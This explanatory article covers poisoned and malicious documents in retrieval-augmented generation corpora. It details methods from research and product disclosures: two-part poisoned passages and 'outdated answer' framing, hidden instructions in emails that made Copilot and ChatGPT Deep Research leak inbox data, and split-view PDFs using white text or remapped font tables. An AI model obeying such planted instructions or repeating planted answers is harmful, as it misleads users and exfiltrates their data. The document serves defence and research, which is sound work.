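# Keeping poisoned and malicious documents out of a retrieval corpus

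## How documents enter a retrieval corpus, and what a poisoned document is

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages fetched from a stored collection of documents when the question is asked. Organisations use it to answer questions from material that was not in the model's training data, such as internal policies, product manuals or this week's news. The stored collection, cut into passages and indexed for search, is the retrieval corpus. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, separates the roles of the components: the corpus determines what can be found, the retriever selects passages from it, and the language model uses those passages to write a response. Anyone who can get a document into the corpus can therefore influence the answers without changing the model, the retriever or the user's question.

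Suppose a company's staff ask questions of an assistant built this way. Every night, a single run called an ingestion job fetches, processes and indexes 20,000 documents from the company's internal wiki, PDFs sent by suppliers, and public web pages.

### From file to answer

One of the 20,000 is a PDF in which a pump supplier explains how to pay its invoices, with the bank account number on page two. The job fetches the file and stores a copy. An extractor, which turns PDFs and Office documents into plain text, then processes it. Next the job splits the text into chunks, the passages that the system indexes and retrieves as units. It may split the text at a fixed length, with some overlap so that a sentence at the border keeps its context, or it may follow the document's own sections. An embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar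 meaning close together. Finally the job writes the chunks and their embeddings into the index.

*Securing the RAG ingestion pipeline*, a post on the Amazon Web Services (AWS) security blog, describes a commercial service that follows the same sequence. The service also keeps a table of stored chunks, which the next job uses to determine which chunks to insert, update or delete.

In the morning a buyer asks, "Which account do we pay the pump supplier into?" The retriever embeds the question and compares it with each chunk's embedding, often by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. It returns the top-k, the k chunks with the highest scores. Suppose k is 5 and the chunks score 0.81, 0.78, 0.75, 0.73 and 0.70, with page two of the invoicing guide first. The system pastes these chunks into a prompt with the question and the operator's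 standing instructions, and the model writes an answer that contains the account number.

Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, mark two trust boundaries on this path. Outside documents cross the first when the job acquires them, and retrieved passages cross the second when they join the prompt. The model treats parsing, chunking and indexing as internal steps that an attacker reaches only indirectly, through what came in upstream. (This is a little generous to parsing, since the extractor has to open whatever bytes the first boundary let through.)

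The second boundary is weak because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, explains in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. An account number and a sentence telling the model to disregard the other documents both arrive as text in the prompt. According to Schneider (2026) in *RAG security*, security teams tend to filter what users type but trust what the corpus returns, even though both end up in the same prompt.

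### Poisoned documents and malicious files

A poisoned document is one that an attacker has written or altered to change the system's answers or actions, through a false claim or an embedded instruction. An attacker might make a false claim by replacing the account number in the invoicing guide with their own, or they might leave the number alone and add an instruction telling any AI system to give out a different one. Attackers may also want the system to withhold answers. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) also tests attacks that make the system refuse a question it should have answered, and attacks that make it refuse every question containing a trigger word. If the assistant can open links or run code, the attacker may want it to do so.

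A malicious file is built to exploit or exhaust the software that processes it. Examples include a PDF that crashes the extractor and an archive that unpacks until it fills the disk. The file does its damage during parsing, before anyone queries the corpus, and its text may be blank or true. A file can be both malicious and poisoned, but the two problems need different checks, because a virus scanner will pass a PDF that contains a forged account number but no malware.

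For a poisoned document to work, two things have to happen later. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set them out as conditions on a malicious text P, given a target question Q and the answer R that the attacker wants:

1. Retrieval: P is among the top-k chunks for Q.
2. Generation: the model produces R when it receives Q with P as context.

With the scores above, a poisoned text meets the first condition if it scores higher than 0.70, the score of the fifth-best chunk already in the corpus. Meeting one condition can make it harder to meet the other. A text that only repeats the question will rank very high but supply no answer, while a text written only to push the false answer may rank too low to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues address this by joining two pieces of text, each written to meet one condition, and a handful of these combined texts was enough for the attack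 to work in a corpus of millions.

They apply the second condition to P alone, reasoning that a text which suffices by itself will probably also work alongside other retrieved texts. This is stricter than an attack requires. Schneider points out that some malicious instructions become apparent only once the prompt combines several retrieved passages. A document containing half of such an instruction would fail the test but could still do harm.

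Neither condition requires intent. If a clerk mistypes the account number on a wiki page, the page may well satisfy both, and the buyer's payment is still misdirected. This is an honest error, because nobody made the page to change the assistant's answers. Researchers test honest errors and deliberate poison separately. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) singles out a benchmark made of misinformation that was already circulating on the web, whereas most others use synthetic poison. The difference hardly matters to an operator checking a page, who wants the wrong number kept out in either case. It matters afterwards, because the clerk, unlike an attacker, will not study the check and rewrite the page to get past it.

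NIST's taxonomy uses what the attacker controls to distinguish document poisoning from two other attacks that often go by similar names. In training-data poisoning, the attacker controls some of the data from which a model learns, and the effect remains in the model's parameters even if the sample is later deleted. A poisoned document leaves the parameters unchanged and works only while it is in the corpus. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile instruction into the question box. Someone who poisons a document instead controls a resource that the system will take in later, and the person who gets the bad answer is usually a stranger who asked an innocent question.

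Using instructions embedded in a document to attack a model is usually called indirect prompt injection. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes these instructions, which reach the model through retrieval, from those that reach it through the query. A document that works only by making a false claim is not an injection, and a scanner that looks for commands will find none in it.

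### Cases near the border

An outdated policy page on the wiki is an honest error if it was correct when written and nobody took it down. It becomes poison if someone changes the date to make it look current. Attackers can also make correct information look outdated. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) constructs texts that describe the correct answer as outdated and the false one as the latest finding. A rule of preferring whatever is presented as newest would filter out the outdated wiki page but help this attack.

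A satirical article among the public web pages was written for people who would get the joke, so it is not poisoned either, even if the assistant repeats it as fact. Chunking makes that more likely, since the label marking the article as satire may be in a header that ends up in another chunk. Somebody who copies the article onto a serious-looking page and drops the label has altered it, and the copy is poisoned. Somebody else might get the original article, unchanged, onto the list of pages to fetch, hoping that the assistant will take it literally. That person has neither written nor altered anything, so the definition does not strictly cover them, but an operator should treat this as the same attack because they added the article to mislead the assistant.

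The vendor's flattering product page is the hardest of these to classify. Zou and colleagues include answers biased towards one brand among the things an attacker may want. A page where a vendor calls its own pump the best on the market is ordinary advertising, aimed at buyers. If the page also tells AI assistants to rank this pump first, it is plainly poisoned. Some pages fall between these two cases because a marketing department has tuned them so that retrievers return them and models repeat their claims, though every sentence is defensible. The definition depends on purpose, which a scanner cannot determine from the text, and two careful reviewers could disagree about such a page. Showing the source beside the answer, which AWS recommends on general grounds, at least lets the user see whose opinion it is.

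By contrast, an accurate document that carries a hidden instruction is clearly poisoned. AWS describes a similar case, in which an attacker adds a second link, in white text on a white background, to a genuine guide to downloading a company's software. A human reviewer sees only the correct link, but the extractor passes both to the index. The rest of the guide is accurate, so checking the facts in its visible text would not reveal the attack.

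### Who can write to the corpus

*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes the attacker that most of the literature assumes. This attacker can write to part of the source material, but cannot control what users ask and has little or no access to the retriever and the model. In the nightly job, four kinds of people fit that description.

When the job fetches pages from the open web, the public can control what they contain by hosting a page or editing one that accepts edits. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) adds forums, user uploads and customer-support tickets to the list of partly open channels. The tickets are easy to overlook because they sit in an internal system, even though customers write them.

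A supplier writes its own PDFs and may have an interest in what the assistant tells buyers. Nouyep and colleagues grade corpus sources as internal, authenticated or open, and they put untrusted third-party suppliers in the open class with the internet. A contract does not by itself move a supplier out of the open class.

Restricting a corpus to internal sources makes four of the risks in Nouyep and colleagues' catalogue less likely but eliminates none of them, because employees can still edit sources such as the wiki. Schneider gives an example from August 2024. Researchers found that any member of a Slack workspace could post instructions in a public channel, and that Slack's AI feature might later retrieve them while answering a colleague. The feature could then build a phishing link that leaked data from that colleague's conversation. Slack patched the flaw on the day it acknowledged it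 and reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

The last kind of attacker takes over someone else's source, such as a supplier's mailbox, an employee's account or a lapsed web domain. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes this attacker in its threat model because a document from such a source can have valid provenance (a correct record of where it came from) and still be malicious. The job's log would show that the pump supplier sent a PDF, as it does every month.

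### Checking at ingestion and checking at question time

An operator can check documents when the ingestion job brings them in, or check the retrieved passages each time a user asks a question. Malicious files have to be checked at ingestion, because the extractor will have opened them long before a user asks anything. Poisoned documents can be checked at either point, and the first argument for ingestion is that each document needs only one check. If the invoicing guide turns up in the results for 400 questions over a year, a check at question time runs 400 times, each time while somebody waits for an answer. The ingestion job also has to check documents that no question will ever retrieve, but it runs overnight, so it can use slower tools or set a document aside for a person to look at. According to the survey by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, many of the defences that act after retrieval need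 extra runs of a model or access to its internals.

A check at ingestion can also keep a poisoned document from reaching any user, provided that the system hides new documents until the check has finished. Some systems may show them immediately instead, to keep results fresh. In experiments reported in the preprint *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, harmless documents first appeared after 6.3 seconds when the store waited for the verdict, and within 3 milliseconds when it showed them at once. That delay might matter for a live news feed, but not for a job that runs overnight.

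A check at ingestion runs before anyone knows what the buyer will ask, which other passages will be retrieved with the invoicing guide, or what the model will produce from them together. Another preprint, by Pathak and Sharma, examines one consequence. Their attacker adds a small group of documents that are each unremarkable but together fill the whole top-k for one question. Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier to recognise such groups from the documents' embeddings and a set of sample questions. It easily separated them from ordinary uploads, but did no better than chance against legitimate documents placed in the same thinly covered region of the embedding space. A monitor that tracked real questions did far better, because many users ask about a legitimate new topic, whereas hardly any question except the target retrieves the attacker's group.

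The result applies to checks that use only the documents and sample questions, and Pathak and Sharma expressly exclude checks on who supplied a document. Their monitor also has weaknesses, since an attacker can target a popular question or submit fake questions to make the planted topic seem in demand. They recommend using both a lightweight check at ingestion and a monitor on live questions. Researchers working on defences have so far focused mostly on the later stages. In the survey by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 42 of 64 attack papers begin by planting something in the corpus or its equivalent, but only 4 of 56 defence papers start there. These counts cover only academic papers, so they don't show how many operators already check what they ingest.

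## How few documents an attack needs

One forged invoicing guide may be enough to mislead the company's assistant, even if its corpus holds millions of chunks. The retriever ranks chunks by relevance to the question, only the top-k reach the model, and the model tends to answer as if their contents were true. If all of this is true, an attacker has to outscore only the few chunks closest to one question and can ignore the rest of the corpus.

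In the pump-supplier example, the score to beat was 0.70. If the company adds a million chunks about canteen menus and parking permits, that score stays the same, because only a chunk that scores above 0.70 for the buyer's question can raise it.

A larger corpus helps if some of the new chunks resemble the question. Suppose one ordinary chunk in ten million outscores the forged guide. A corpus of 50 million then contains about five chunks that outrank it, enough to push it out of the top five. But if an attacker rewrites the guide so that only one chunk in a hundred million outscores it, the corpus needs about 500 million chunks to push it out, and rewriting a page takes much less work than collecting another 450 million chunks. If the guide is retrieved, it is one of the five chunks the model receives, whatever the size of the corpus.

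There is reason to expect models to accept what they retrieve, though only experiments can settle whether they do. Operators set up RAG so that a current document will override what the model learned in training, and a model that accepts genuine updates may also accept a forged one. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) cites earlier findings that models often follow a retrieved passage that contradicts their training if it is coherent and sounds authoritative.

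### Five documents per question

Zou and colleagues (USENIX Security 2025) tested the whole chain with their two-part texts. If the attacker has no access to the retriever, the first part is a copy of the target question, because an exact copy is the closest match. If the attacker has the retriever's parameters, an algorithm adjusts the first part to score even higher with the retriever. The second part is a passage of about 30 words, written by a language model, that states the false answer as fact. When a trial run with the passage did not produce the false answer, the researchers had the model write another. This took fewer than three attempts on average.

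The experiment used 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three public question sets, with five planted texts per question and five passages retrieved each time. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the answer the attacker wanted. The ranges below cover eight models: PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three of Vicuna.

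| Question set | Texts in the corpus | ASR, retriever unknown | ASR, retriever known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 88–97% | 94–99% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 93–99% | 91–99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89–96% | 74–93% |

Access to the retriever made little difference, so an operator would have gained little by keeping the choice of embedding model secret.

The high figures are partly due to the set-up. The attacker planted five texts, and the retriever returned five. On Natural Questions, the planted texts filled 96% of those places even when the attacker did not know the retriever, so the models rarely saw a correct passage that contradicted them.

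Zou and colleagues also tested each half of the attack alone. Texts that only repeated the question always reached the model but succeeded on just 3% of Natural Questions. Passages that stated the false answer without the copied question succeeded on 69% of Natural Questions and on every HotpotQA question. Misinformation on the right subject can therefore be enough without a copied question, so defenders cannot rely on finding one at the top of the page.

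More elaborate systems resisted the attack somewhat better. Two designs intended to make better use of retrieved passages still had attack success rates between 70% and 87%. Against an agent that searches in several steps, the attack succeeded on 72%, 58% and 52% of questions from the three sets. Filters for odd wording and duplicate text helped little.

The planted texts changed the answers to at most 0.4% of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted. An operator who tracks the assistant's overall accuracy would probably not notice the attack.

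### What happens as the corpus grows

Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages, about eight times as many as in the Natural Questions corpus. When the attacker did not know the retriever, the attack success rate on the same questions was 95%, compared with 97% on the smaller corpus.

In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) measured the effect of corpus size more systematically, planting one fluent document for each of 3,452 questions from the Natural Questions dataset in corpora of increasing size. The attacker has the retriever's parameters, and Llama-2-7B-Chat answers the questions. GPT-4 judges whether each answer endorses the false claim, a stricter test than checking the output for the false answer's wording, as Zou and colleagues did. On the 361,000-passage corpus, the attack's success rate was 57.5% by GPT-4's judgment and 68.9% by wording.

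| Passages in the corpus | Poisoned document in the top 10 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 1 million | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 5 million | 79.3% | 49.1% |
| 10 million | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| 21 million | 74.2% | 41.5% |

Making the corpus 210 times as large reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by 18 percentage points, or a little under a third. Up to 10 million passages, each tenfold increase lowered ASR by about seven points. The last increase, only a doubling, lowered it by nearly five, so the decline may be getting steeper. However, the figures from 5 million passages upwards come from 1,500 questions and have a margin of error of 2 to 2.5 points.

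The attack success rate fell faster than the retrieval rate, and Qian suggests that genuine passages retrieved alongside the poisoned one diluted its influence. The passages added to enlarge the corpus were a general sample of Wikipedia. A much smaller number of passages that answered the questions would probably have weakened the attack more.

### One document among five

When the retriever gives the model five passages, an attacker can crowd out every genuine one by planting five texts. A single planted text reaches the model alongside four others that may contradict it.

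CorruptRAG, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that presents the correct answer as outdated, works within this limit. On Natural Questions, its two variants succeeded on 85% to 97% of questions across GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo. Zou and colleagues' attack, limited to one document and without knowledge of the retriever, succeeded on 52% to 69%. The retriever found both attacks' documents at least 98% of the time, so the gap comes from the documents' content rather than their rank. The attacks also faced limited competing evidence, since most questions in a sample of 50 had fewer than three passages in the top five that supported the correct answer.

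Zhurekbay and colleagues take a similar approach. Their passage, of at most 100 words, names the correct answer, denies it and gives a plausible reason why earlier sources got it wrong. When they removed the denial, the attack success rate fell by 17 points on average.

The paper compares this attack with four other single-document attacks on eight models, using 100 questions from each of the same three sets. The cheaper models were Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and the stronger ones were GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash. Every attack did worse on the stronger group. DenialRAG's average fell the most, from 83.5% to 53.2%, while CorruptRAG's fell only from 76.5% to 64.7%.

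The difference was largest on GPT-5.5, where DenialRAG succeeded on 31% to 44% of questions, depending on the question set, and CorruptRAG on 69% to 91%. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can check a flat denial against what it learned in training, but cannot use that knowledge to tell whether an answer has changed since. If they are right, better models alone will not protect facts that change, such as a supplier's bank account.

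Newer models were not always safer. A crude planted instruction succeeded on 36% to 59% of questions with GPT-4o, 91% to 99% with GPT-5.2 and 53% to 57% with GPT-5.5.

Of the models in these experiments, only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash came out in 2026. The most effective of the five attacks succeeded against them on 48% to 91% of questions, depending on the model and question set. One document was often enough to mislead them, but far from always.

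In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) add an invented history to the false update. Their document describes events that supposedly changed the answer and lists institutions that supposedly confirm the new one. They report attack success rates from 61% to 91% on four small models, two Llama and two Qwen.

These results are weak evidence about large corpora. The Natural Questions index held only 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside 100 poisoned documents, a limit that Lu and colleagues acknowledge. In their largest main test, with 9,139 genuine passages from MS-MARCO, ASR was 61% to 63%. The figures are also noisy. With Llama 3 on Natural Questions, ASR was 88% in the main run and 71% in another experiment with the same listed settings. That gap is much wider than the attack's five-point lead over the next-best attack in the main run.

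### Defences that act at question time

Zhurekbay and colleagues also tested five published defences that leave the poisoned document in the corpus and are meant to limit its effect when a user asks a question. The table shows DenialRAG's ASR on Natural Questions for three of the six models in that test.

| Defence | What it does | Mistral-7B | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89% | 69% | 60% |
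| Paraphrase | Rewords the question before retrieval | 78% | 55% | 52% |
| InstructRAG | Tells the model to treat passages sceptically | 86% | 19% | 28% |
| TrustRAG | Drops passages that conflict with the others or with the model's knowledge | 53% | 36% | 26% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from separate groups of passages and takes a vote | 17% | 15% | 8% |
| AstuteRAG | Has the model reconcile the passages with its own knowledge | 77% | 8% | 62% |

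AstuteRAG nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.2 but had no effect on DeepSeek-V4-flash, so an operator cannot assume that a defence that works on one model will work on another. RobustRAG was the most consistent defence. It takes a vote across groups of documents, which suits this attack because a single malicious document can sway only its own group. Even so, the single-document attack still succeeded 42% of the time on HotpotQA with LLaMA-3.1-8B, and an attacker with several documents could sway more groups.

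Voting is also slow. Qian tested a similar defence in which the model answered from each of five passages separately. This took five times as long and lowered the attack success rate from 57.5% to 38.2%.

Zhurekbay and colleagues did not run the defences on GPT-5.5, and their attacker does not know which defence is in place. They report only the attack success rate (ASR), not how many correct answers are lost when each defence is used.

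### How far the results carry over

In all of these experiments the attacker knows the target question in advance, but its exact wording matters only moderately. When Zou and colleagues reworded the questions, the attack success rate for an attacker who didn't know the retriever fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. In Qian's harder test, the false answer had to persist across three rewordings, and success dropped from 57.5% to 38.9%.

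The attack can fail if a user asks a related question instead of the one the attacker expected. With the simpler variant of CorruptRAG, a document that gives a false answer to "What century do we live in?" does not change the answer to "Are we living in the 19th century?" The other variant rewrites the document to cover such questions too. Guessing the question is hard if people ask the assistant about anything at all, but in the company's case any supplier can guess that buyers will ask which account to pay.

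The questions also have short factual answers, because researchers can easily check whether a short answer matches the attacker's. Zou and colleagues tried one other task, in which the model decides whether passages support a claim, and their attack succeeded 97% of the time with the retriever unknown, but the model still chose among only three fixed verdicts. Qian's experiments leave out long summaries and extracting information from documents. A false account number in a two-page summary of supplier terms could do as much damage as a false one-line answer, but these experiments don't measure how often an attack would put one there.

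Well-covered topics ought to be harder to attack, and some results support this. When Zou and colleagues had the system retrieve 50 passages on HotpotQA, genuine passages outnumbered planted ones by about nine to one, and the attack success rate fell to 41% with the retriever unknown to the attacker. The CorruptRAG paper tested a defence that supplies additional correct knowledge. This defence cut the success rate of the one-document version of Zou and colleagues' attack from 69% to 14%, but cut CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%.

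The attack can also fail when a question concerns a well-established fact, such as the speed of light. Qian attributes about 18% of the attack's failures to such facts, for which the model's answer matched what it had already learned.

An internal corpus may offer neither kind of protection. The benchmark questions are about public facts, many of which will have been in a model's training data. The pump supplier's account number is unlikely to have been there, and the corpus may contain only one page that gives it. Attacks on questions about private facts like this could well succeed more often than the benchmark results suggest, although none of these experiments used private company documents.

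### Demonstrations in deployed products

Researchers have also studied the problem in commercial assistants. *ConfusedPilot* (2024) examines Copilot for Microsoft 365, which answers questions using a company's internal documents. The attacker is an untrusted employee who wants Copilot to give a colleague a corrupted answer and relies on the colleague's trust in the tool. Of the product cases, this is the most like the forged invoicing guide.

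Other demonstrated attacks use email to steal data. When an assistant can search a mailbox, anyone who knows the address can add a document to the corpus by sending an email. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw that came to light in February 2024. A phishing email could make Copilot search the inbox for sensitive information and hide it in a link, which leaked the data only if the user clicked. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon dealt with a data leak in its Amazon Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links.

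A later attack on Copilot, EchoLeak, needed no click. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts how the firm Aim Security sent an email that caused Copilot to retrieve other data and encode it in a request the attacker could observe. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The subtitle of the paper *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It was real-world in that it worked on a production system, but it was a controlled demonstration. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no attacks on customers that used it.

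ShadowLeak, covered in the same threat analysis, worked similarly against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions for the research agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address that carried the data to the attacker. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August.

Like the Slack flaw of 2024, these are all researchers' demonstrations, not attacks on real victims. They show that one hostile document can work against a product in everyday use, but not how many such documents are already in real corpora. The lack of known victims is only weakly reassuring, because some of these attacks are hard for a customer to see. ShadowLeak sent the data from the service's side, so the request might never have appeared in the user's browser or in the monitoring on the company's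 own devices.

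## Opening files safely and extracting the text a reader would see

The extractor has to open the pump supplier's PDF before the ingestion job can check the claims in it. The file may contain an attack on the extractor, or the extractor may work as designed and still return text that differs from what a person would see on the page. Isolation and patching help only with attacks on the extractor, because a file can be valid even when its extracted text differs from the visible page.

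### Files that attack the extractor

Apache Tika is an open-source extractor for PDFs, Office files and many other formats. A flaw in it, CVE-2025-66516, let an attacker use a single PDF to reach other files and servers.

PDFs can contain forms written in XFA, a format based on XML. An XML file can define an external entity, a short name that the parser replaces with content from a file or web address. An attacker could include a form whose entity pointed to a file on the company's server or an address on its internal network, and Tika, a text extraction tool, would open it. Allison (2025), in *CVE-2025-54988*, warned that an attacker might read sensitive data this way or send requests to internal and outside servers.

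In a RAG system, the stolen data might turn up in answers. If the parser inserts a server file's contents into the extracted text, the job will chunk and index them like any other passage, and anyone who can query the assistant can ask for them. According to stack.watch's *Recent Apache Tika Security Vulnerabilities*, a flaw published in July 2026 let an attacker make Tika copy other files on the server into its output if the attacker could place files in a directory that an application later parsed.

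### Type checks, isolation and patching

A file-type check limits which parsers an attacker can reach. The job compares the file's extension with its first bytes (a PDF normally starts with "%PDF") and rejects the file if they don't match or the type is not on a short list. Word, Excel and PowerPoint files are all ZIP archives, so the job has to look inside them to tell them apart. If the company accepts only PDFs, Office files and web pages, it can turn off every other parser. That would have prevented attacks through the July flaw, which was in the parser for ISA-Tab, a format for describing biology experiments. It would not have stopped the XFA attack, which used a real PDF.

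Apache Tika's *Security Model* warns that attackers can also craft files to defeat type detection. A polyglot, for instance, is valid in two formats, so the check may identify it as a PDF while the extractor opens it as something else. Telling the extractor which parser to use, instead of letting it detect the type again, reduces this risk.

Isolation limits the damage when an attack succeeds. The same document advises operators to assume that a hostile file may crash, hang or take over the parsing process. The job can start a separate process for each file, with no network access, no passwords and no files except the one it is parsing, and accept only text in return. In the XFA attack, a request to an internal address would then fail, and a request for a local file would return nothing sensitive. Blocking the network alone is not enough, because the parser could still copy a local file into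 the extracted text.

Apache Tika 4 can parse each document in its own process, with limits on memory and time. These limits also help against archives that unpack to an enormous size. The operator still has to block the process's network access separately. Tika's documentation advises against ever running the extractor in the same process as an indexer or search system. Tika also supplies a mock parser that hangs or runs out of memory on demand, so operators can test whether the job survives.

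Even a well-isolated extractor returns untrusted text. Tika's output includes any links, control characters and spreadsheet formulas the document contained, so software that displays the text has to clean it first.

The first advisory on the Tika vulnerability CVE-2025-66516, in August 2025, listed only the PDF module as affected. *CVE-2025-66516* (Allison, 2025) corrected this in December. The attack entered through the PDF module, but the faulty code was in Tika's core library, so anyone who had updated the module but left the core below version 3.2.2 was still vulnerable. The Hacker News' *Critical XXE Bug CVE-2025-66516 (CVSS 10.0) Hits Apache Tika, Requires Urgent Patch* (2025) reported the maximum severity score, although NIST's *CVE-2025-66516 Detail* carries no score from NIST itself. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-54988* lists no workaround that met the company's standards, so operators could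 not count on changing settings instead of patching.

An operator needs an inventory of every library inside the extractor, including those bundled with another product, because new flaws will keep appearing. Apache Tika's *Security* lists dozens of fixed flaws in Tika and its components, many of which caused infinite loops or runaway memory use. Since an update can also change the extracted text, it makes sense to run a sample of documents through the old and new versions and compare the output.

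### Why a PDF can contain two different texts

A PDF page consists largely of drawing commands. To draw a character, the page gives a numeric code, and the font contains the shape for that code. A program that displays the page needs only the shape, but one that extracts text must look up the code's letter or digit in a separate table called ToUnicode. If the table is missing, the extractor falls back on the names of the shapes, and if those are missing too, on the raw code.

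The PDF standard doesn't require a character's shape to match its entry in the font's table. Suppose the invoicing guide shows the account number 40718823. An attacker can set that number in its own font and change the font's table so that 4 becomes 5, 0 becomes 1, 7 becomes 9, and so on. The page still shows 40718823, but the extractor returns 51906642. The file contains no hidden text, and the other numbers on the page are extracted correctly because they use a different font.

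Keeping a PDF's displayed text separate from its extractable text lets people search and copy text set in unusual fonts. A related feature called ActualText lets an author specify what a screen reader should read aloud for a stretch of the page. PDF is much older than language models, and its designers had no reason to require that the displayed and extractable text match.

In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) call a file that exploits this separation a split-view PDF. They used a language model to suggest places in the PDF standard where programs might disagree, then tested 532 groups of files on several open-source PDF programs. The programs extracted different text in 72 groups. Liu and Ming then merged groups with the same cause and kept only files that looked stable on screen, which left 25 "extraction gaps" in four families.

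| Family | Gaps | How the text comes to differ from the page |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 3 | The file declares text that differs from the characters it draws |
| Hidden text | 11 | The file contains text that is white, transparent, covered, off the page or otherwise invisible |
| Reading order | 3 | The file stores visible words in a different order from the one on the page |
| Font decoding | 8 | Font information is missing or incomplete, and the extractor guesses the wrong characters |

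Liu and Ming found no direct counterpart for 14 of the 25 in earlier work on PDFs and language models. The white link in AWS's download guide is a type of hidden text, but a filter for hidden text would miss the altered account number.

### Testing split-view PDFs

Liu and Ming tested 16 PDF processing stacks (PDF readers, extraction libraries and document converters) with one small file for each gap. All of them had gaps. Among the ten that both draw pages and extract text, Adobe Acrobat had the fewest (9) and Pdfium the most (22). The other six produce text for other software, often language models. Of these, LlamaParse had 10 gaps and PyPDF had 20. Some of the low counts are less reassuring than they look, because a stack that crashed or dropped the text was not counted as having that gap.

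In March 2026, they then sent realistic documents through official APIs to seven commercial services, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3, Grok 4.2, Kimi K2.6, Qwen-Long and GLM-5.1. In some tests, they asked for a summary of a page whose extracted text contained an additional claim. In others, they asked a question whose answer differed between the page and the extracted text. The number of gaps exposed ranged from 12 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4.

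A gap counted as exposed if any form of the attack worked even once in ten attempts, but most of the successful attacks were repeatable. Of 169 successful pairings of a gap and a service across the two kinds of test, 161 worked at least eight times out of ten. When Liu and Ming removed the gap and left the visible page unchanged, none of 1,260 runs gave the attacker's claim or answer.

The software that reads the file seems to matter more than the model. Three Anthropic models of different capability exposed the same 15 gaps, while GPT-5.4 exposed 21 through OpenAI's interface and 17 through Microsoft Azure. GPT-5.5 exposed 18. The three gaps it no longer exposed relied on text that was off the page or almost zero in size.

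These tests gave the model the whole document, so they did not involve retrieval. In a corpus, a poisoned passage would still have to rank in the top-k results, and chunking might split it. However, retrieval would probably not be much of an obstacle here, because the altered account number is in the chunk that answers the buyer's question.

#### Filters, and a web chat that changed at 120 pages

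OpenDataLoader was the only tool in the study advertised as having built-in filters against hidden prompts in PDFs. It removed tiny text, text of zero height and text in layers that the file switches off. It let through eight other kinds of hidden text, as well as the altered character table and two changes of reading order. The service running Kimi K2.6 mostly removed hidden paragraphs but often missed a few hidden characters next to visible ones. For example, a page might show the code "LARK-27" while the extracted text read "LARK-27XQ9".

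Gemini's web chat did much better at first. It exposed none of the 25 gaps on one-page files, probably because it read an image of the page instead of the file's text. Liu and Ming then padded the files with harmless pages and put the attack on the last one. The chat still exposed no gaps at 40 and 80 pages, but it exposed 21 at 120 pages. The service probably switches to text extraction for long documents to save money, although the study observed only the behaviour. The user gets no notice of the change. If an operator builds a similar shortcut, an attacker can get round the defence by padding a PDF, which takes almost no effort.

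#### How often ordinary files look suspicious

A scanner can look for the structures that make these gaps possible, such as a substitute text declaration or a drawing command that paints nothing. Liu and Ming built such a scanner and ran it on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers. The table gives the share of files that triggered at least one rule in each family.

| Family | Web PDFs | Academic papers |
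|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Font decoding | 0.24% | 6.81% |

The rules for semantic overrides would flag about 23 of 5,000 web PDFs, few enough for a person to inspect, while the font rules would flag about 340 of 5,000 academic papers. Liu and Ming examined 30 of the font findings by hand, and all were harmless. Most came from papers made with TeX, a typesetting system that often leaves out the ToUnicode table. They recommend using the scanner to decide which files need a closer look, not to reject them.

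The evidence that the detector catches attacks is weaker. Every rule fired on the test file for the gap it was written to detect, but that is a minimum requirement. On seven samples from a separate attack toolkit, the detector flagged five and missed two that used document metadata and zero-width characters, neither of which the 25 gaps cover.

### Office documents

The problem extends beyond PDFs. *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, an earlier study by Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025), examines document loaders, the components that read files into a RAG system. According to OwnYourAI's summary, the study's *PhantomText* toolkit automates 19 techniques for hiding false information or instructions in PDFs, Word files and web pages.

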